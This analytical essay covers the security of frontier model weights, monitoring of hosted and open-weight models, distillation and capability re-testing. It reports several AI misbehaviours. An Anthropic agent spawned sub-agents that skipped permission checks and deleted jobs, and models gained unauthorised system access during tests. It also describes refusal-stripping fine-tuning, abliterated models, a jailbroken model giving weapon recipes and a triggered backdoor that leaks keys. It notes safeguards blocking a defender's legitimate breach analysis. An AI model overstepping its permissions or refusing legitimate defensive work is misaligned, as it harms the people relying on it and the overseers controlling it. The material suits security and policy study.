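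When a customer uses a model through a cloud company, the cloud company may see signs of misuse or of an unexpected ability that the developer does not, and the developer may need the company to pass them on. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to work out secure ways of sharing such data in advance.

Each partner with a copy is another place from which someone could steal the weights. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic's earlier policy addressed this risk by requiring the company to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. A contract cannot restore control once a copy has leaked. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week people had posted them on several websites in violation of the terms, and Meta's legal rights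 over those copies did not put LLaMA back under its control. The comparison is limited, because a large cloud company has far better security than a typical research group and much more to lose.

### Custom models and missing logs

Customer fine-tuning on the developer's servers is easier to monitor because the customer changes the model's behaviour without receiving the weights, so the developer can still test the result and delete it. But the number of custom models makes monitoring difficult. Re-testing the original may not show what a version trained on a customer's specialised data can do, so the developer has to decide which versions to test separately.

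With zero data retention, the weights stay secure and the developer can still withdraw the model, but much of the evidence about how it was used is lost after automatic systems check it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required customers to accept data retention, and many objected because they wanted to use the model with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

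Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces the replacement, which stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. According to The Stack, customers must still keep data that Anthropic's automatic systems can check for misuse, but they choose how long to keep it. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and the three largest American cloud companies, and plans to introduce it in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

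Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that when those systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. This could work well against a rogue employee or an intruder, because the customer knows its own staff and systems better than Anthropic does. It works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model.

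It is also less suited to finding new abilities. A bank's security team will want to know whether someone is misusing its account, but has little reason to tell Anthropic that the bank's agents have started completing tasks they used to fail. Anthropic may also find it harder to investigate past use. If an outside researcher publishes a dangerous technique, a developer with its own logs can search for earlier uses and see whether they succeeded. If customers hold the logs, the developer needs their cooperation, and some may already have deleted the relevant records.

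## How well are frontier model weights protected?

How well model weights are protected depends on who is trying to steal them. Measures that stop a lone hobbyist may not slow down an intelligence agency, so the scale that companies and their critics most often use is based on the type of attacker.

RAND, an American research institute, introduced this scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights (attack vectors) in nine categories, from persuading an employee to reveal a password to a military takeover. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by resources and expertise, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. For example, an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, while the most capable state might have a more than 80% chance.

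A low chance of success for one method can be misleading, because an attacker can try several. Someone with five independent methods, each with a 20% chance of success, would have a 67% chance that at least one works. Real methods are rarely independent, since the same alarm may catch several of them. RAND advises companies to build overlapping defences because attackers can try more than one method.

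Each of RAND's five security levels is a set of measures designed to stop one class of attacker. SL1 consists of basic, off-the-shelf measures that work only against amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop organised cybercrime and insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable states. RAND offered the levels as guidelines rather than requirements, and said that some of the measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible.

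RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, provides the detailed list of measures that companies still needed to reach SL3. It contains 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST publishes for computer systems in general. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months.

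The number of controls a company has in place is a poor measure of its security. A company could have 250 of the 262 controls and its weights could still be easy to steal if the missing ones governed who can copy them.

### How the main controls work

In 2024 RAND recommended several measures for companies to adopt first. None was widely used at the time, but RAND thought companies could introduce all of them within a year. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes ten of the company's controls and shows how some of this advice works in practice.

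RAND's first recommendation was to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. This is difficult for a company with many customers. Anthropic, for example, offers its main models through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it cannot keep the weights in one place.

A model's weights are only as safe as their least protected copy. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. The two differ in their classifiers, which block more requests on Fable 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, without any classifiers.

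RAND also advised companies to reduce the number of people who can reach the weights. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve each request for access. Only company-managed devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and staff with special privileges on the cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour. These measures make a stolen password less useful, because the thief also needs an approved device and a physical security key, and has to act quickly.

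Limits on outgoing data slow theft because model weights are large and can run to several terabytes. A thief copying 2 terabytes at one gigabit per second would finish in about four and a half hours. If the company limited the connection to 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk.

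Hardened interfaces let people and programs use a model but not extract its weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to give its researchers convenient tools that did not require direct access to the weights. RAND also recommended confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a processor is working on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights.

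These measures do less against people who need access for their jobs. Companies therefore also run insider programmes, which try to spot employees who might steal or who might be bribed or threatened. Anthropic's 2024 plans included teaching staff about these risks, encouraging them to report concerns, and hiring outside experts to simulate thefts, some of them by insiders.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

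In late 2026 the Financial Times, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its questions.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes one critic on the record. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what a company needs against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

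Anthropic has published an assessment of itself similar to this rating, which is based on two unnamed people and would be weak evidence on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its security programme was meant to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but that it had not yet made the investments needed to stop nation states that can combine several unknown software flaws in one attack. According to rud.is, the August report again put such attackers out of scope, and Anthropic said that no leading developer could currently stop them.

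Anthropic and OpenAI did not contradict the rating in their replies to the Financial Times, and neither gave a level on RAND's scale. According to Gupta, Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to work together on the problem. OpenAI called the security of its models one of its main priorities and said it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic* on the Greek news site Newsit.

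OpenAI has published less than Anthropic about its controls, so much of what outsiders know comes from the press. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 *Financial Times* article describes several of them. The systems that held the weights could not connect to the internet without specific approval. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers isolated from other networks and used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. This information is more than a year old and came from unnamed sources, so it shows what kind of protection OpenAI was building but not how strong that protection is now.

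Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's controls either. The August report lists the same ten controls as the February one, but rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing the weaknesses would help attackers, but readers can't tell whether the redacted caveats are minor exceptions or serious gaps.

Anthropic also said in its risk report on Mythos Preview that it had found errors in its processes, including those for security, while developing the model. It did not think the errors posed a significant safety risk at that level of capability, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

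### The insiders that Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic calls its current protection for its more dangerous models ASL-3. The name resembles RAND's SL3, but the two cover different sets of attackers, and they differ most on insiders.

Anthropic's 2024 plans for its ASL-3 standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it had to protect against. In May 2025 the company changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and described this as a minor revision. That same month, it released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

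The February 2026 report defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Because the definition is based on access rather than skill, an engineer with no background in espionage would count if their job involved running the model. As worded, the definition might also cover some employees of a cloud company that hosts the model.

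Anthropic has controls that make theft harder for these people, such as approval by a second employee, but it doesn't claim that the controls are sufficient. RAND designed SL3 to deal with insider threats, so a company could fully meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and still fall short of SL3. This is consistent with Rosen's judgement.

ASL-3 also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic does not apply ASL-3 to every model. In February it considered Claude Haiku 4.5 not capable enough to need it, although a stolen copy could become more capable later.

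### What the policies ask for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table compares the two for the thresholds where weight theft matters most.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
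| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Fully automate the company's AI research, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Ambitious research projects on security, and central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, and protection against even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive |

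Anthropic does not commit to following the SL4 recommendation regardless of what competitors do. The exact level recommended also depends on which capable attackers remain outside a credible system of safety rules. Two developers that both followed such rules would not need to treat each other as potential thieves.

If the companies are at or just below SL3, they are at least one level below what Anthropic recommends for the two more serious thresholds. Whether this is already a problem depends on whether any model has crossed one of those thresholds. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report rates the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty. It gives the same rating to the risk from automated research, with less confidence than before, because models now score too high on the company's best tests for the results to be informative.

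This uncertainty matters because security takes a long time to build. A developer can tighten a classifier in days, but it can't quickly replace its data centres or hire and vet a new workforce. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan for them years in advance. A company that waited for a clear test result before starting would have to protect a dangerous model with security built for a weaker one.

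In its August report, as rud.is summarises it, Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting weights is becoming harder. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. AI also improves attackers' skills faster than defenders can strengthen their systems. And each new safeguard on the hosted model, such as stricter checks on customers, makes the weights more attractive to anyone who wants unrestricted use of the model. Better monitoring of customers can therefore increase the risk of theft unless the weights also become more secure.

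### Why stronger security slows research

Researchers at an AI company constantly run, alter and compare models. Almost every measure that makes the weights harder to steal also slows some of this work. If two people must approve each use of the weights, an experiment may have to wait until the second person is free. If a computer has no connection to outside networks, its users can't download a new software library directly.

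Rosen said that going beyond the current level of security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, which could slow model development. Newmoney's Greek account of the same *Financial Times* report adds that the measures would be expensive at a time when the companies are competing for the lead. None of these accounts estimates the delay, so it is unclear how much research a company would give up for each level of security.

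Security measures can be inconvenient day to day. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the name Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the "Strawberry tent" before discussing the project in shared offices, according to Babel. This rule mainly protected ideas rather than weights. In a separate framework for protecting such ideas, RAND points out that they are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A competitor with the same ideas and enough chips might train a similar model without stealing anything.

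In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks while it built better safeguards. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The pause was meant to control what the models did, rather than to prevent theft, but it shows that a leading company can stop part of its research for security reasons and resume it later.

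Some security measures barely inconvenience researchers. A physical security key adds seconds to a login, and a good tool that keeps the weights out of reach may be easier to use than direct access. Measures that separate people and machines from one another probably burden researchers the most, and these are the ones Rosen considers necessary to defend against a state.

Competition makes each company reluctant to pay for stronger security measures alone. A legal requirement would reduce this problem by imposing the same cost on every company it covered, though foreign competitors might escape it. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, as possible models for AI. Rosen also wants the government to share classified assessments of foreign hackers with AI companies and lend them its own security experts. Companies cannot easily prepare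 for methods that only intelligence agencies know about.

### Would a developer notice a theft?

A hosted model keeps working as before after its weights are stolen, so the developer can detect the theft only through traces of the copying, such as an unusual login or a large data transfer.

Anthropic collects its security logs in one place, where automatic systems look for suspicious patterns. In 2024 it also planned to set out decoys, including fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an attempt to open one is a strong sign of an intruder. But decoys only help detect people who try to open them, and an insider who works with the real weights would already know where the real ones are.

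Misuse is hardest to detect when the access is authorised. The log may look much the same whether an engineer loads a model to test it or to steal it. A patient thief could also send the weights out in pieces too small to set off an alarm.

No public test shows how often a company would catch a real theft of model weights. Several incidents at Anthropic show how long other problems can go unnoticed, though none involved the weights.

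Bloomberg reported unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to rud.is, contractors got a key through a flaw in a data collection platform and could reach the model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so for nearly all of that time nobody at the company knew.

A much longer failure involved contractors who rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers against biological weapons did not run on their conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the model without these classifiers. According to rud.is, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so the problem did not show up in the logs. Anthropic later searched the conversations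 it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. One of these agents deleted many other jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were gone. If the agent had copied files instead, nothing would have been missing to alert the company. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover everything staff do with AI on sensitive machines.

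These examples all come from Anthropic because it published them, and they don't show that its competitors do better. Weights may be better guarded than contractor accounts or internal computing jobs. Even so, the incidents are a reason to doubt that a developer would quickly notice a skilled thief trying to stay hidden.

### Weak protection and actual theft

The Financial Times reported on how well the companies could resist an attack. Newmoney points out that the report did not find that anyone had stolen a model. Weak security does not mean a theft has happened, though some of the coverage, with its warnings about Chinese hackers, makes this easy to forget.

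The best-known security incidents of recent years fall short of a break-in that took the weights of a leading hosted model:

- The LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023 were copies that Meta had already given to researchers.
- After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This requires access to the model's answers rather than its weights.
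- In March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through public links, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports. The files came from the system Anthropic uses to manage its published content, and included a draft blog post about its new model.
- The contractors who used Mythos Preview did not get its weights, according to Anthropic's account.

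If a state had stolen a model's weights, the public might well not know. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep the theft secret, since the developer might otherwise warn possible victims and fix the flaw that let the agency in. The developer might not know about the theft, or might tell only the government. Criminals would be somewhat more likely to reveal a theft, because they would probably try to sell the weights, demand a ransom or publish them.

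## What can still be monitored once others hold the weights or a copy of the capability?

A model can leave its developer's control without being stolen. Some developers publish their weights, and a rival can copy part of a hosted model's capability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Either way, the new holder can run the published model or the copy on its own machines. A developer that publishes weights can choose the date and test the model first, but it has to notice distillation in its traffic.

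### Testing what others could make of the model

Tests of an open-weight model have to cover both the version the developer releases and the versions other people will make from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides these people into four groups, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. This division is of limited use, because a professional team can remove a model's refusals and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

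Tse and colleagues come from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured ability than a hosted one. They want developers to leave a larger safety buffer between an open-weight model's measured ability and a capability threshold, to allow for later gains.

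OpenAI published a detailed test of this kind in August 2025, when it released its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward.

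Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts. A tester who had used only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the model's underlying capability.

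For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data. For some of this data, OpenAI's o3 model inserted errors into laboratory instructions for gpt-oss to find. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

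The hacking results changed much less. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 competition puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. It hadn't been refusing these tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help.

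OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" threshold in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Both findings supported the release.

I find the first more reassuring than the second. If every developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of small steps can add up to a dangerous one, as Wallace and colleagues warn. They also acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and fairly little training data. A better scaffold might fix some of the weaknesses they saw. Fang and colleagues' program for GPT-4, for example, included a prompt urging it not to give up. OpenAI can repeat the study with newer techniques, but it could not withdraw the published weights if the result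 were worse.

### Release practice in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also considers different attackers depending on how the company releases a model. For hosted models without a fine-tuning service, Meta considers people who can only send requests. For open-weight models, it also considers people who can train the model further.

Meta's framework has become less strict about models rated "high" risk. In the 2025 version, that rating meant "Do not release". Since April 2026 it has meant "Deploy with mitigations", provided that tests show the mitigations reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta could do this for a hosted model by screening requests on its own servers, but an open-weight model would need mitigations that still work after someone else has retrained it.

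One of Meta's example criteria is that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Meta says it may require more of riskier releases. But OpenAI's fine-tuning removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, so even a very high score on such a test would be weak evidence of what people could get from published weights.

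Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing dual-use risks. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened access more widely through its servers, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets the developer watch how customers use the model while it can still decide not to publish the weights. However, a short period of hosted use can't reveal techniques people invent later.

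Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because users cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. But users can still supply the missing information through documents or a search tool. Removing only some of the material may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction.

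Methods that make a finished model forget what it has learned are more fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated these methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) covers safeguards for every stage from choosing training data to monitoring after release, and its abstract lists 16 open technical challenges.

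### Which safeguards can no longer be enforced?

Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper in October 2026 for organisations that run open-weight models themselves. In it, they warn that safeguards operated by a model's provider "are no longer universally enforceable", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A bank that downloads a model can still filter requests, limit access and keep logs. The developer cannot make other operators do the same, so whether these safeguards are in place depends on who runs the model.

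| Safeguard | If a careful organisation runs the model | If an attacker runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Usually works, but ordinary fine-tuning can weaken it | The attacker can train the model to comply |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work if the organisation installs them | The attacker leaves them out |
| Access limits and usage logs | The organisation sets and checks them | The attacker can ignore them |
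| A corrected version from the developer | Helps once the organisation installs it | The attacker keeps the old version |

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to keep watching for new variants, misuse techniques and reported flaws after they start using a model. Attackers can read the same reports and may act on them first. Retraining and redistributing a model may take too long, so the two companies recommend controls that organisations can update quickly.

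An organisation also needs to know which version of a model it has. Someone may have altered the model before uploading it again, and the original developer's test results may not apply to the altered copy. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend digital signatures, which let the recipient check that a file matches the one the developer published. Behavioural tests are a poor substitute because they could easily miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which then leaked a project's passwords and keys when a particular trigger appeared.

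### What outsiders can still learn

Publishing the weights makes a model's capabilities easier to monitor, though it makes misuse and other use harder to track. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test like CAISI's of DeepSeek V4 Pro whenever a new technique appears. Because the weights stay the same, an evaluator can compare an old scaffold with a new one without worrying that the developer has updated the model. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model and study its internal activity, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do.

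Public comparisons help, though they don't all measure capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a leaderboard that tests how open-weight and hosted models respond to harmful and legitimate requests. A model that refuses the right requests could therefore score well even as each new scaffold makes it much more capable.

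Independent researchers find weaknesses without being commissioned to look for them. The security company Mindgard spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the model then offered bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but got no reply. The experiment shows that the model would answer such requests, but experts would have to check whether the instructions would work.

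Sites that distribute models provide another kind of evidence. Hugging Face, the largest of them, lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a term for models that someone has modified to stop them refusing requests. This shows that modified models are easy to find, but not how many people use them. Download counts don't show that either, because one downloaded copy might serve thousands of people or none, and the counts leave out copies that users pass on among themselves.

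Researchers can sometimes trace a modified model back to the original, or mark the weights so that copies remain recognisable. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort. They also cite evidence that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can look for misuse and close accounts, much as the developer of a hosted model can. Governments can also regulate these companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban on a dangerous model could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, but could not easily reach companies in other countries. A ban would probably reduce ordinary use much more than use by a foreign state.

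Developers of open-weight models can also learn from misuse of hosted models, for instance by testing their own with scaffolds that attackers have used with Claude. Tse and colleagues recommend this indirect monitoring, along with shared warnings about incidents, but acknowledge that it does not make up for being unable to see how people use the model.

### The case for open weights

The UK AI Security Institute says open-weight systems increase transparency, let many more people look for flaws, and reduce market concentration. It also warns that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from these systems.

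More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed an open letter in July 2026 urging American policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, saying the opposite was at least as likely.

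Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips for running open-weight models and was about to buy Hugging Face, while Anthropic sells access to hosted models. Signing the letter was a fairly small commitment. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, notes that Google and OpenAI supported it but did not join the alliance NVIDIA formed three days later to share open security tools.

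The signatories had a recent example of an open-weight model being used for defence. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, apparently because it looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse and contain the breach, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

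This is good evidence that a defender can need a model that nobody else can restrict. It is weaker evidence that the strongest models should have open weights, because companies could also arrange in advance for trusted defenders to use hosted models with fewer restrictions. But this would help only defenders who joined before an attack, and they would still need the provider's approval.

That dependence can be a serious disadvantage for customers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access too. An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it if the developer withdraws it or raises the price. But the developer also can't cut off access when somebody finds a dangerous new use for the model, because any guarantee against being cut off protects dangerous users too.

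### Distillation

To distil a hosted model, a copier sends it many questions and trains another model to produce similar answers. Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent this, but the copier has to use the developer's servers, which gives the developer a chance to notice the traffic and close the accounts.

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes one such case, which The Indian Express describes as a large, hidden effort to copy the abilities of an Anthropic model into another system without permission. Anthropic says it stopped the harmful activity in every case and shared what it learned with governments and other companies. Closing the accounts prevents further copying, but the copier keeps the answers already collected.

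Distillation is hard to prove, even when many people suspect it. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reported that in July 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE wrote that many suspect industrial-scale distillation, but that there was no evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Mythos. Two companies can also produce similar models because they use similar methods and public data.

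Some abilities clearly transfer when one model is trained on another's outputs. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the smaller models became much better at step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and programming. Answers in these subjects are often easy to check, so anyone copying the ability can discard the wrong ones before training.

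The ability to do long hacking tasks may be harder to copy. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues had an early version of o3 solve hacking puzzles, kept only the successful attempts, and trained gpt-oss on them. gpt-oss did not improve, even when they had it rewrite the examples in its own words. This was one experiment with a model that had already had a lot of similar training, so a weaker model might have gained more. Still, the result suggests that someone copying a model can't assume every skill will transfer.

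Safeguards on the hosted model may limit what a copier gets. If the model refuses to help with biological weapons, the copier has no helpful answers on that subject to use as training data. But the copier can still collect answers about ordinary biology, and general reasoning ability could make the new model more useful for dangerous work. The copier also doesn't have to train the new model to refuse anything.

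The abilities of a distilled copy are harder for a developer to estimate than those of a stolen one, because the distilled copy has different weights and may have learned only some of the original model's skills. If the developer kept the copier's questions and the model's answers, it could train a small model on them to see what skills a model can learn from them. The copy's abilities would also depend on what model the copier started with and what other data it used.

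### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models soon match a hosted one, keeping the hosted model's weights secret protects its abilities for only a limited time. Goemans and colleagues argue that rules focused on individual models depend largely on hosted models staying ahead of open-weight ones. An attacker who finds a good enough open-weight model does not need to get past a hosted model's safeguards.

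Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, estimate that the strongest open-weight models perform about 15% below closed ones. The lag in months depends on how fast closed models improve. If closed models' scores rose by 30% a year, the open-weight models would be about seven months behind, and if they rose by 15% a year, about 14 months behind.

A single average can also hide large differences between skills. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 is behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If the company is right about its own product, the lag on that task has disappeared. The lag in a dangerous skill, such as planning laboratory work, could be longer or shorter than average.

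Suppose open-weight models take seven months to match a newly released hosted model. Someone who steals the hosted model's weights on release day gets at most about seven months' advantage over people who wait for an open-weight equivalent, and someone who steals them four months later gets about three. After seven months, guarding the hosted model does little to keep its abilities from attackers, provided that the open-weight models have matched its most dangerous skills and not just its average score.

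Good security is still worthwhile, because the same systems will protect the next model. A company that lets its older models leak may be unable to protect its newest one. Security also preserves the company's lead, which gives defenders time to fix software or prepare for other misuse before the capability becomes freely available. Distillation can shorten that time even if nobody steals the weights.

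Usage monitoring also remains useful after open-weight models catch up on some tasks. The largest open-weight models are hard to run, so many attackers may prefer a hosted service. The people described in Anthropic's September report went to considerable trouble to keep using Claude, although they could have downloaded other models. Some may have found Claude more capable, and others may have found it more convenient.

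A developer with a limited security budget benefits most from protecting models that have a dangerous skill no open-weight model yet matches. To identify those models, it has to re-test the leading open-weight models alongside its own, using the same scaffolds and fine-tuning.

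## Why can a re-test miss a real gain?

A capability test measures only what the testers managed to get out of a model. If they pick an unsuitable scaffold or end each run too early, they can record the same score as last time even though other people have learned to do much more with the same weights. Goemans and colleagues call this elicitation failure.

The choice of scaffold alone can hide much of what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, in the benchmark's neutral scaffold. In a proprietary scaffold called Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral score is fairer for comparing companies, because rivals could not use the other scaffold, but a developer needs the higher score to know what its own model can do. Liu and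 Han found much smaller differences between general-purpose scaffolds for programming, so findings about scaffolds on one kind of task may not hold for another.

Testers can also leave out simple techniques. Some of the evaluations that Anthropic reviewed in 2024 lacked best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N separate attempts and a person or program picks the best. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. As with extra tokens, this helps only if the picker can recognise a success. A developer that omits the technique from two rounds of testing may get similar low scores both times, which would look like good evidence that nothing had changed.

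METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a more careful process. METR first tries out scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the chosen set-up on a separate, larger set, to guard against picking a scaffold that suits only the development tasks. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens, and several people review any suspicious runs. The model could finish the roughly 1,000 runs in a day, but with repairs and reviews the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

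Only seven of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cover elicitation. Naver's does not, so the company could re-test every three months, as scheduled, and still use the same weak test each time.

### Refusals and restricted data

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. This affected the research firm SemiAnalysis's benchmark of long work tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra came third, with 9.6%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish account of the results, safety filters lowered both models' scores. Without the three fields in which the filters intervened, Astra comes first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology, which SemiAnalysis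 attributed to its looser filters.

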